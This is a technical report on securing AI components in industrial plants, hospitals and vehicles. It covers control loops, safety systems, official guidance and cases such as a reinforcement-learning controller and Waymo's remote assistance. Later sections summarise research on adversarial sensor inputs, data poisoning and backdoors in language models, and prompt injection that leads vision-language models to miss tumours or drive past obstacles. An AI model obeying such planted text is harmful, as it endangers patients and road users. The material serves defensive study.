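# Security engineering for AI in industrial, medical and transport systems

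## Physical systems run by software, and where AI is used in them

Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a refinery, a water network, a railway's signals or an office block's heating. Information technology (IT) consists of the computers and networks that handle data. Both need security, meaning protection against deliberate interference, but most security methods were developed for IT and transfer badly to OT. An hour's outage of a payroll server makes people wait, whereas a chemical reaction continues even when the computer that runs the reactor goes down. Medical devices and vehicles pose the same difficulty, and the term "physical systems" covers them as well as OT.

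Companies now put AI components into physical systems run by software. An AI component is a learned model and the software that runs it. Many of these components only advise a person, but some move valves or steer cars. How to secure them depends first on how the equipment works without AI.

### A pump, a tank and a float switch

A pump that keeps a water tank filled to 3 metres is a simple example of a control loop. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, usually a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller compares the reading with the target, called the set point, and speeds up or slows down the pump. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The level changes, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US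 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A human operator watches the process on a screen, called the human-machine interface, and can change the set point there.

Now suppose the sensor sticks at 2.5 metres. At that level the tank needs water, so the controller keeps pumping. The operator's screen uses the same sensor and also shows 2.5 metres, so the operator has no reason to worry until the tank overflows. The tank therefore has a float switch near the top that cuts the pump's power regardless of the controller's commands. The switch is a simple safety system, meaning separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment cannot cause harm, which for this tank means the pump is off.

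A safety system protects the plant because it is separate from the control system. If it relied on the controller's level reading, it would fail when that reading did. According to NIST, plants historically kept the two systems physically separate, while some newer products let them communicate or combine them in one device. This gives operators more information, but it may also give a fault or an intruder a route from one system to the other.

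"Off" is not always safe, either. If the same pump fed fire hydrants or cooled a furnace, stopping it would be the hazard.

A hospital infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, has all the same parts in one case. Its sensors measure pressure in the line and look for air bubbles, a built-in processor is the controller, a motor is the actuator, and the nurse enters the rate on the front panel. A protective circuit, the counterpart of the float switch, stops the motor and sounds an alarm when it detects air. Stopping is usually the safe state for a painkiller, but it may not be for a drug that maintains the patient's blood pressure. In a car, wheel-speed sensors feed a brake control unit, which operates valves in the brake lines, and the dashboard is the operator screen. Most cars also have a hydraulic path from pedal to brakes that still works if the control unit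 fails.

### What IT and OT each protect first

Corporate security programmes usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with the data), then availability (the system delivers its service when needed). For OT, NIST's guide puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. Elsewhere the guide puts integrity before availability, but safety still comes first and confidentiality last. Confidentiality matters least for the tank, for example, because a stranger gains very little by learning that it holds 2.7 metres of water but can cause a flood by changing that number.

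An IT department can reboot a misbehaving server, but a plant often cannot reboot a controller without stopping production. Plants schedule outages days or weeks ahead, so security patches also arrive late. A two-second delay is harmless for an email, but it can make a valve command wrong by the time it arrives. NIST gives IT components a life of three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, with some systems lasting beyond 20. Manufacturers also sized many controllers for the industrial job alone, so there may be no memory or processing power left for security software.

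Safety and security are easily confused, and some languages have a single word for both. Safety is freedom from physical harm caused by a system's behaviour. The stuck level sensor is a safety problem that involves no adversary. Someone who copies the plant's drawings has breached its security but has not yet harmed anyone. An intruder who alters the controller so that the tank overflows causes both a security breach and a safety problem.

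Security measures can also conflict with safety. Office computers lock after a few minutes of inactivity and shut out anyone who mistypes a password too often, which is good security. If the operator screen at a water tank followed the same rule, an operator who repeatedly mistyped the password during an alarm would be unable to enter commands while the water rose. NIST says, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It advises controlling access to OT strictly without hampering operators' use of the machine. A plant might leave that screen unlocked and lock the control room instead. This is a compensating control, a protection used when a weakness cannot be fixed directly.

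### Availability as a number

Engineers calculate availability from two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the system runs before it breaks. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it takes to get the system working again.

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A controller that fails once every 1,000 hours of running and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 1,000 / 1,001, or about 99.9%. It is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

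Repair time matters as much as failure rate, and OT equipment can be at remote sites that are hard to reach. If a technician needs a full day to reach and fix the same controller, availability falls to 1,000 / 1,024, or about 97.7%, and downtime rises to about 205 hours a year, even though the controller fails no more often than before.

The usual remedy is a second controller running in parallel. If the two fail independently and either can do the job, both are down at once for about one millionth of the time, or roughly half a minute a year. This calculation works for worn-out parts but not for attacks, because an attacker can disable the second controller with whatever disabled the first. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. The calculation also doesn't account for when the downtime occurs. Nearly nine hours of downtime is a nuisance if spread over quiet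 nights but could be a disaster during a flood.

### Two official guides and the Purdue levels

NIST wrote its guide before the current wave of AI. It began a revision in January 2026, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). Two newer documents cover topics that the 2023 edition treats lightly or leaves out.

The first is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from the United States and six allied countries. The agencies ask owners and operators of critical infrastructure to understand AI's particular risks, check whether they need AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

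The other is *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA issued in April 2026 with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Under zero trust, a security approach developed for IT, defenders assume an intruder is already inside the network and check every request for access, wherever it comes from. The agencies recommend its principles for OT but call the "blanket application" of IT-focused zero-trust tools "neither reasonable nor feasible", citing availability, safety and the long life of old equipment.

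The December 2025 guidance uses the Purdue model to describe where AI is used in a plant. This widely accepted model sorts industrial networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. The agencies list AI uses for each level, some established and some only potential.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators, such as the tank's level sensor and pump | Source of data for training models and for spotting significant deviations |
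| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models for detecting local anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the control software for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, the databases of past process readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
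| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Large language models and AI agents for improving workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

At Levels 0 to 3, CISA and its partners mostly find predictive models, which learn from past readings to estimate a quantity or flag an anomaly. Large language models, which generate text in response to text, belong mostly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. AI agents, which choose and carry out actions through other software, also belong mostly at these levels. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

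No row of the table describes a model adjusting valves to run a process from hour to hour. Load balancing at Level 1 comes closest. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices and AI may respond too slowly. Operators may be giving AI more control than the agencies advise. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) describes factories, electric grids and data centres moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, with some operators exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security, does not say how many plants have done this, but at least one case is well documented.

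### A distillation column, a stroke alert and a robotaxi

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, purifies the ingredient butadiene in a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Conventional automation had failed to control two valves there, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The company turned the task over to reinforcement learning software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score on a measure that its designers set.

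The model learned by trial and error on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption, the first in the world for direct control of a plant by reinforcement learning. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years.

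This AI controls the plant within fixed, rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stay active, and operators can switch the AI off and go back to ordinary control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators rang a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

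The reported gain is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual operation, but every account of the project comes from the vendor, its customer or coverage that the vendor sponsored. One of the plant's staff puts the model's reliability at 100%, which the record is too short to establish. If model failures occur at random at a steady rate, four years without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one every 16 months. The record does show that a learned model can run a narrow, well-understood task for years when other equipment is in place to catch its mistakes.

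Hospital imaging provides an example of AI in an advisory role. In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised ContaCT, software from the company Viz.ai that examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for signs of a blocked large artery, a common cause of severe stroke. When it finds them, it alerts a specialist by phone. The specialist looks at the scan and decides what to do, while the hospital's normal reading of the scan goes ahead in parallel. The software does not control the scanner or act on the patient. If it fails, the hospital loses the early warning but still gets a diagnosis from the normal reading, provided that staff have not begun to treat the absence of an alert as a clean result. CISA and its partners list the same hazard for industrial plants, where operators who rely on an AI may miss whatever it misses.

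Robotaxis are at the other end of the range. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, and the AI steers, brakes and accelerates. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the service at 14 cities in September 2026, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. In California alone, the company gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

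When a Waymo car's software encounters something ambiguous, it can still send a question to a human remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the answer is only advice, which the software may use or reject. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says a car may stop despite the assistant's input if its software rates stopping as the safest course.

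In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman reads the industry's definitions to mean that a remote worker who supplies even one additional input can count as a driver, even without an accelerator pedal. On this reading, a car that asks for help might drop for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, where the system drives itself within set conditions, to Level 2, where a human driver must supervise. Whether remote staff are drivers is partly a legal question, but it also matters for security. If they only advise, the software can reject bad suggestions sent by an intruder on their channel, but if they are in effect driving, that channel is part of the car's controls.

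A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars could depend on answers from remote assistants. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm before crossing and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that from about 5 p.m. requests far exceeded their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service.

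Between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo says that ordinary traffic caused some of them and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand, and emergency crews moved a car in two cases that the company knows of. No component had failed in the way the availability formula counts. Each waiting car was doing what its designers intended, but standing still was not a safe state for a car in the middle of a blacked-out junction. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them.

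## How an AI component can be misled or disabled

Suppose the water plant adds AI to manage maintenance of its pump. A sensor records the pump's vibration, and a learned model uses the readings to estimate when the pump will fail. A language model takes the estimate, looks up the maintenance manual and issues a work order. A supplier trained the first model on records from similar pumps, and both models run on a server elsewhere on the network. An attacker could interfere with this system at five points without touching the pump.

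| Point of attack | What the attacker must reach | Effect on the AI component | Possible physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | The sensor, its surroundings or the link that carries its readings | A sound model gives a wrong estimate | A worn pump keeps running, or staff dismantle a healthy one |
| Training data and stored records | Records that engineers will later use to build a model | The model learns something false | The same mistake at every pump that uses the model, perhaps months later |
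| Model files and suppliers | The supplier, the update channel or the server that stores the file | A different model runs in place of the tested one | Anything that the model's output can cause |
| Text the model reads | A manual, email, image or street scene that the model will read | The language model follows the attacker's instruction | A wrong work order or, in a car, a wrong manoeuvre |
| Computing and network service | The server, the network or the radio link | Answers come late or not at all | The pump runs unwatched; a drone may crash |

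### Sensor readings

A valid login shows which device sent a reading, and a cryptographic check shows that nobody changed it on the way, but neither shows that the reading is true. If someone points a hairdryer at a thermostat, it will report a very hot room in an intact message from the right address. The stuck level sensor at the water tank would also have passed both checks.

An attacker can mislead a drone by broadcasting a false GPS signal, without logging in to anything. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such signals corrupt the drone's estimate of its own state and lead to unsafe behaviour. An attacker who has got into a plant's network can change sensor readings remotely. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) gives an example from a water-treatment testbed, where false readings make a tank look fuller than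 it is. The controller keeps pumping water out until the tank is empty, which can burn out the pump.

That attack works on any controller, with or without AI. Learned models have a further weakness, because very small changes to the input can have large effects on the output. A model is a formula with many fitted coefficients, and it produces an answer for any numbers it receives. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, and it can do harm even if the software has no bugs.

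Suppose a toy model adds up 100 sensor readings. If random noise moves each reading up or down by 0.01, the errors mostly cancel and the total shifts by about 0.1. If an attacker moves all 100 readings by 0.01 in the same direction, the total shifts by 1, even though each reading has changed no more than it did under the noise. Real models are more complicated than sums, but an attacker can still search for the changes that affect the output most.

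Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, ran such a search on models that predict pressure and flow inside a heat exchanger. The models take 102 inputs and normally err by about 1.5%. Altering just three inputs, within plausible physical limits, pushed the error above 30% in 94.5% of 310 test cases for the most vulnerable of four model types, and in 13% to 25% of cases for the other three. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The study assumes that the attacker can already alter readings, and it tests only the models' predictions, so it doesn't show that anyone could damage a reactor this way.

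*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) is the closest match to the pump example, though it used turbofan engines. Its model uses 30 cycles of sensor readings to estimate how many cycles of use an engine has left. The test data contained 10,196 of these 30-cycle windows from 100 simulated engines. The researchers added one fixed pattern of small changes to every engine's readings, so an attacker would not need to compute a new one each time. The estimates moved by 65 cycles on average, and about 70% of the windows from healthy engines now produced a call for immediate maintenance.

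This attack is more a nuisance than a danger, since it mostly creates needless work. Arunkumar and colleagues price an unnecessary job at $200 and a missed failure at $50,000. They also assume the attacker controls the whole window of readings, and getting that control in a real plant would be most of the attacker's work. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. A check based on this rule cut the false-alarm rate from 70% to 0.6%, or to 4.6% against an attacker who knew about the check and worked around it.

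False readings can do more direct damage when the model controls the equipment. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two turbines, one behind the other, with a learned controller that turns them slightly off the wind to get more power from the pair. In the worst case, false readings led to 39% less power than the turbines would have produced by facing the wind. The researchers then trained controllers against a second model that had learned to supply the most harmful errors. Even in its worst case, the best of these controllers produced 7.9% more power than the turbines would have produced by facing the wind. The simulation had no turbulence and a narrow range of winds, so the percentages may not hold for a real wind farm.

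### Training data and stored records

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data used to build a model. The attacker needs write access to the records, or a way to contribute to them, and may have left long before anything goes wrong. In a plant, the obvious target is the historian, the database that stores operational data. CISA and its partners warn that an intruder can also study operational data gathered in one place to plan a more precise attack on the process.

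*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) analyses how false records can lead competent engineers to build a dangerous controller. The engineers describe the process with the equation

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

where x is the state of the process, u is the control action and k counts time steps. They estimate how the process behaves from recorded data and choose a rule, u = Kx, that shrinks any deviation from the target.

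As a made-up example, let x be a single temperature's distance from its target, with A = 1.2 and B = 1. Left alone, a deviation grows by 20% per step. The rule u = −1.2x cancels it in one step. If an attacker has altered the records so that the heater looks weaker than it is, with B = 0.4, the engineers would choose u = −3x, which would cancel the deviation if B really were 0.4. In the real process, where B is still 1, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 3 = −1.8, so the temperature swings from one side of the target to the other, further each time. The attacker in the paper never touches the running system and does not know which design method the engineers will use.

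Larger training sets do not seem to protect language models from poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss it. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so an attacker had to control a share of it about 43 times smaller.

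*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to plant backdoors in health care AI, whatever the size of the data set. It also describes a hypothetical hospital network where an insider slips 250 altered images into a training set of a million, and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Nobody suspects the software for years because the errors look like familiar inequalities in care. The scenario shows why poisoning would be hard to confirm.

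### Model files and suppliers

A finished model is a file of numbers, sometimes billions of them, and reading them reveals very little about what the model will do. An attacker who can swap or edit the file does not need to poison the training data. Swapping or editing the file requires access to the supplier, the update channel or the server where the plant keeps the model. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate data, models and the software that runs them to produce wrong outcomes or get around safety measures.

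Many buyers also fine-tune a model after delivery, which means training it further on their own examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* treats fine-tuning as a way to tamper with medical models. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples needed to compromise a model is nearly constant in fine-tuning, as it is in the original training. A hospital that buys a clean model can therefore still compromise it by fine-tuning it on contaminated examples of its own.

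A supplier can sign the model file digitally, and the plant should check the signature. This check has the same limit as the checks on sensor messages. It shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but if someone tampered with the model before the supplier signed it, the signature will still be valid. A backup copy of that file would contain the same tampering.

Published defences often assume that the model is intact. Arunkumar and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker cannot modify their predictor or the check that guards it, because a check that the attacker can modify "protects nothing".

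### Text the model reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker does not have to break into anything. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records as places where planted text can reach an AI agent. It reports benchmark tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

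Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can fix this completely by telling the database which part is the command and which part is data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between the two. He thinks the problem may never go away entirely. It is therefore sensible to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do. The consequences are much worse if the model can open a valve than if it only drafts emails.

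A vehicle can't protect itself from misleading text by ignoring all text, because it has to obey road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, on edited photographs of real streets. In one test the model mistook an advertisement for an instruction and turned right. In another it drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

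*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, the researchers added text telling the model to overlook the tumour, either in the written request or in an image. The models missed between 17% and 41% of the tumours without the added text and between 57% and 92% with it. The reported attack success rate was 33% to 67%, depending on the model.

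The attacker in this study needs access to the image or the request before it reaches the model. This is plausible because hospitals accept scans from outside clinics, sometimes on a CD, and may send them on to an outside AI company. The result would be a missed cancer if no doctor caught the error. But the study was entirely simulated, used single images and tested general-purpose models from 2024. Even without an attack, those models missed at least a sixth of tumours chosen for being easy to see, so they should not have been used in a clinic anyway. A single-purpose image classifier, such as the stroke-alert software, has no written instructions for an attacker to override, although adversarial inputs might still fool it.

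Text shown on screen can still mislead newer vision-language models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. Misleading text displayed throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of the most robust model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. In a separate test on bleeding, less conspicuous text affected most of the models less. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and these figures don't show how those would perform.

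In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed and digitally inserted signs to mislead vision-language models that choose a vehicle's next action. The attacker has to put a sign in the camera's view and know roughly what instructions the model has, but needs no access to the vehicle's computers. The researchers used more than 100 images across three tasks. On street photographs not used to design the signs, they got the action they wanted from OpenAI's GPT-4o 82% of the time, against 2% with no sign. The open model InternVL gave the target answer 51% of the time with the signs and 33% without them, so the signs account for much less of its result.

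They then put an obstacle in front of a small robot car, so the right command was to stop. With a printed sign in the scene, GPT-4o gave the command to go in 88% to 93% of cases, compared with 4% without the sign. InternVL did so in 42% to 54% of cases, compared with 17%. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. The signs, cameras and lighting were real, but the test used a laboratory car and a research driving system rather than a commercial vehicle.

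Industrial documents have had less attention. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a paper on language models that write compliance documents, found no earlier literature on targeted injection into such industrial documents. Arunkumar and colleagues did plant false passages in a collection of maintenance manuals. The language model that issued the work orders then assigned the urgency the attacker wanted in 29% of cases, despite a prompt written to resist this. The model also made the wrong decision in 41% of cases without an attack, so some of the 29% may be ordinary mistakes.

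### Computing and network service

An attacker who can't mislead a model may still be able to cut it off by overloading the server, breaking the network connection or jamming a radio link. These attacks don't change the model itself. The severity depends on how long the equipment can work without the model's output. A pump can run for days without a maintenance forecast, but a drone may need a correction many times a second.

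*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) simulated an attacker who jams a drone's control link only at chosen moments. The drone failed in all six conditions tested, including those where the attacker had only imprecise information about its position. Vehicles that rely on data from other vehicles or the roadside have a similar weakness in their communication link, which one respondent to a survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) described as a single point of failure.

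Many AI systems sensibly pass doubtful cases to people, but those people can be overloaded. Arunkumar and colleagues note that an attacker who can't change a maintenance decision may still be able to trigger a flood of referrals, and they allow half an hour of a planner's time for each one. Waymo's remote assistants also became a bottleneck during the San Francisco power cut.

### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

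Researchers choose the model, the lighting and the sign in their experiments, so a production car may be much harder to fool. The people who build such cars seem fairly unconcerned about attacks. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* reports a survey in which 84% of the respondents who raised concerns about attacks did academic work. The published percentages are consistent with 16 of 19 people, so this is weak evidence about the industry.

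Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models from leading brands against published attacks that use stickers to hide traffic signs from a camera. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

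One likely reason is that once the system detects a stop sign, it keeps that result until the car has passed the sign, so a hiding attack has to work every time the system checks the camera image. If we assume ten independent checks for simplicity, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so even with a 10% chance per check, it succeeds on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of approaches. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks, the harder kind, on the commercial cars.

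The rest of a driving system can also compensate for a detector's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which also included tracking, planning and control.

Planted text is also less effective outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other internet records and confirmed about 15,300 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems. The 13 models they tested on such pages complied at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its original structure. Most of these instructions were crude, though, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them, and a determined attacker would put in more effort.

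The objection is right about the averages, and success rates from a single component tested in a laboratory poorly predict what happens on the road. But a low average is less reassuring to the owner of a particular system. The 6.67% success rate in the commercial car tests came from two combinations in which the attack always worked and 28 in which it never did. A manufacturer can't tell which group its car is in without testing it, and if the attack works, it probably works on every car with the same software.

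### Confirmed attacks and ordinary errors

The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found are real and deliberate, but they target web crawlers, search tools, customer-support agents and hiring software. Many aren't malicious, since some website owners use them to protect their content or to detect AI visitors. Confirmed attacks on AI components in working plants, hospitals or vehicles are much harder to find. Roy and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for physical damage, but that malicious software sabotaged nuclear equipment through its controllers and involved no learned model.

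Ordinary errors are easier to document than attacks. Burbano and colleagues cite a news report of a Waymo taxi that was confused by a construction worker's hand signals. The worker was trying to direct traffic, so this was a failure of perception, not an attack. The stops during the San Francisco power cut were not caused by an attack either. These cases show that unusual signals and overloaded assistants can disrupt a real service. An attacker could try to create the same conditions deliberately, though these cases are not evidence that anyone has.

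The absence of confirmed attacks is only modestly reassuring, because an attack can look identical to an error. A false maintenance alarm might come from a tampered reading, a worn sensor or a model that no longer matches current conditions. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the original sensor data or images, a record of which model was running and an independent measurement of what the equipment was doing. If the plant kept none of these, it will probably attribute the alarm to a faulty sensor.

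## Old equipment that cannot protect itself

A controller from the 1990s may have too little memory to keep a log, may be unable to verify who sends it commands, and may no longer receive patches from its manufacturer. Legacy equipment like this still does its job but lacks modern security features or vendor support. An AI component installed today will often get its readings from such devices.

### Why equipment outlives its security design

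Suppose the water plant installed its pump controller in 2004, in a locked building, on a cable that ran only to the operator's screen. Anyone who could reach the cable could also reach the pump, so checking the sender of each command would have added cost and very little protection. Ten years later the company connected the site to its office network to collect readings, and later a contractor added a cellular modem to avoid driving to the site. The controller still runs the pump well, but far more people can now reach it.

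Replacement is slow. If a company keeps each controller for 20 years and spreads its purchases evenly, it replaces 5% of them a year. Even if every new controller can check who is sending commands, half of the company's controllers still won't be able to after ten years. New controllers may also have to use the old method to communicate with older ones. New products are not always better, either. OT products commonly have weak authentication, limited logging and insecure default passwords, according to CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a January 2025 guide for buyers.

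Hospitals have the same problem with computers inside medical equipment. An MRI scanner's magnet can work for 15 years or more, but Microsoft has usually supported each version of Windows for about ten. A scanner with a Windows control computer may therefore spend its last years on an operating system that gets no routine patches. The hospital often can't just install a newer version, because the manufacturer tested the scanner with the old one.

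### Commands that anyone can send

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages between devices. Modbus, one of the most common in industry, dates from 1979. A Modbus command contains little more than the number of the device, the type of action, a memory address and a value. It has no field for a password or a signature. A controller that receives a well-formed command to set the pump speed to zero will carry it out, whether it came from the operator's screen or a stranger's laptop. Readings have no password or signature either, so an intruder on the network can also send the operator's screen a false water level.

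In 2024, malicious software called FrostyGoop used Modbus commands to disable heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings, according to *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025).

Some manufacturers have since added protection. Siemens added authentication and encryption to its S7 protocol in 2014, but the update does not work on the older S7-300 controllers. Cars have a similar weakness. In most cars, the brake unit, engine unit and dashboard exchange messages over a CAN bus, a shared cable with a protocol from the 1980s. A standard CAN message has a label for its contents but no proof of who sent it, so a device connected to the cable can imitate any other.

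Secure versions of the main industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few operators use them. CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food to find out why. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators said that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did, sometimes with licence fees on top. They also worried about outages. Many preferred to spend the money on dividing up and monitoring their networks, because those costs were easier to predict and justify.

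### Why a routine scan can stop a controller

An IT department usually identifies the devices on its network by active scanning. Software sends messages to every address, tries the entry points for different services and records the responses. It may also send unusual requests to work out which software version a device has. Office servers get this kind of traffic all the time and discard what they don't recognise.

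An old controller may use one small processor to handle network traffic and run the control loop. It may accept only a few connections at once, and its programmers may have tested it only with messages from the manufacturer's own software. A burst of requests can use up those connections and cut off the operator's screen, or take processor time that the control loop needs. An unexpected message can crash the controller, which may stay down until someone restarts it. In their April 2026 guidance on zero trust, CISA and its partners warn against typical active scanning without deep knowledge of the system, because it "may knock a legacy device offline".

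An overnight security scan of every address on a hospital's network could reach infusion pumps and patient monitors as well as office computers. If the scan froze a pump delivering a drug to maintain blood pressure, it would endanger the patient.

OT teams therefore rely mostly on passive monitoring, where a device listens to existing traffic and sends nothing. This can miss controllers that rarely transmit. CISA and its partners say that automated tools may give only partial results, particularly in heavily segmented networks, so staff may have to walk round the plant and record the equipment themselves. Any AI agent that a company uses to keep track of its computers also needs to be restricted to passive monitoring on OT networks, since scanning is the normal way to do that job in IT.

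### Devices exposed to the internet

Rodda and Mavroudis looked for OT devices that anyone on the internet can reach. They used Shodan, a company that scans the internet continually and sells access to its results. Their search covered 15 protocols, including Modbus, S7, BACnet (for heating and ventilation in large buildings) and NMEA (for navigation equipment on ships). They found 68,243 devices, with the largest concentrations in North America and Europe. Modbus was the most common protocol.

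Many of these devices report their model and software version, so the researchers could compare them with lists of known flaws. The most common controller among those using EtherNet/IP, another industrial protocol, was the MicroLogix 1400 from Rockwell Automation. About 1,200 of these still ran software with a flaw, public since January 2018, that could let an attacker run programs on the controller. Nearly 200 lacked a patch that had been available since July 2021, and Rockwell was still offering the vulnerable version for download. Siemens owners did somewhat better, but about half of the Siemens devices the researchers checked were unpatched. Owners may not know about a flaw or may be unwilling to stop the equipment to fix it.

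The total is only a rough measure of danger. Some of the devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Shodan identifies only some of them. The search also missed devices with unusual settings. A version number suggests that a flaw is present, but it doesn't show whether a vulnerable MicroLogix runs a town's water supply or an ornamental fountain.

In July 2026 attackers targeted MicroLogix controllers at US water utilities, changing their network addresses and setting passwords that locked operators out. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

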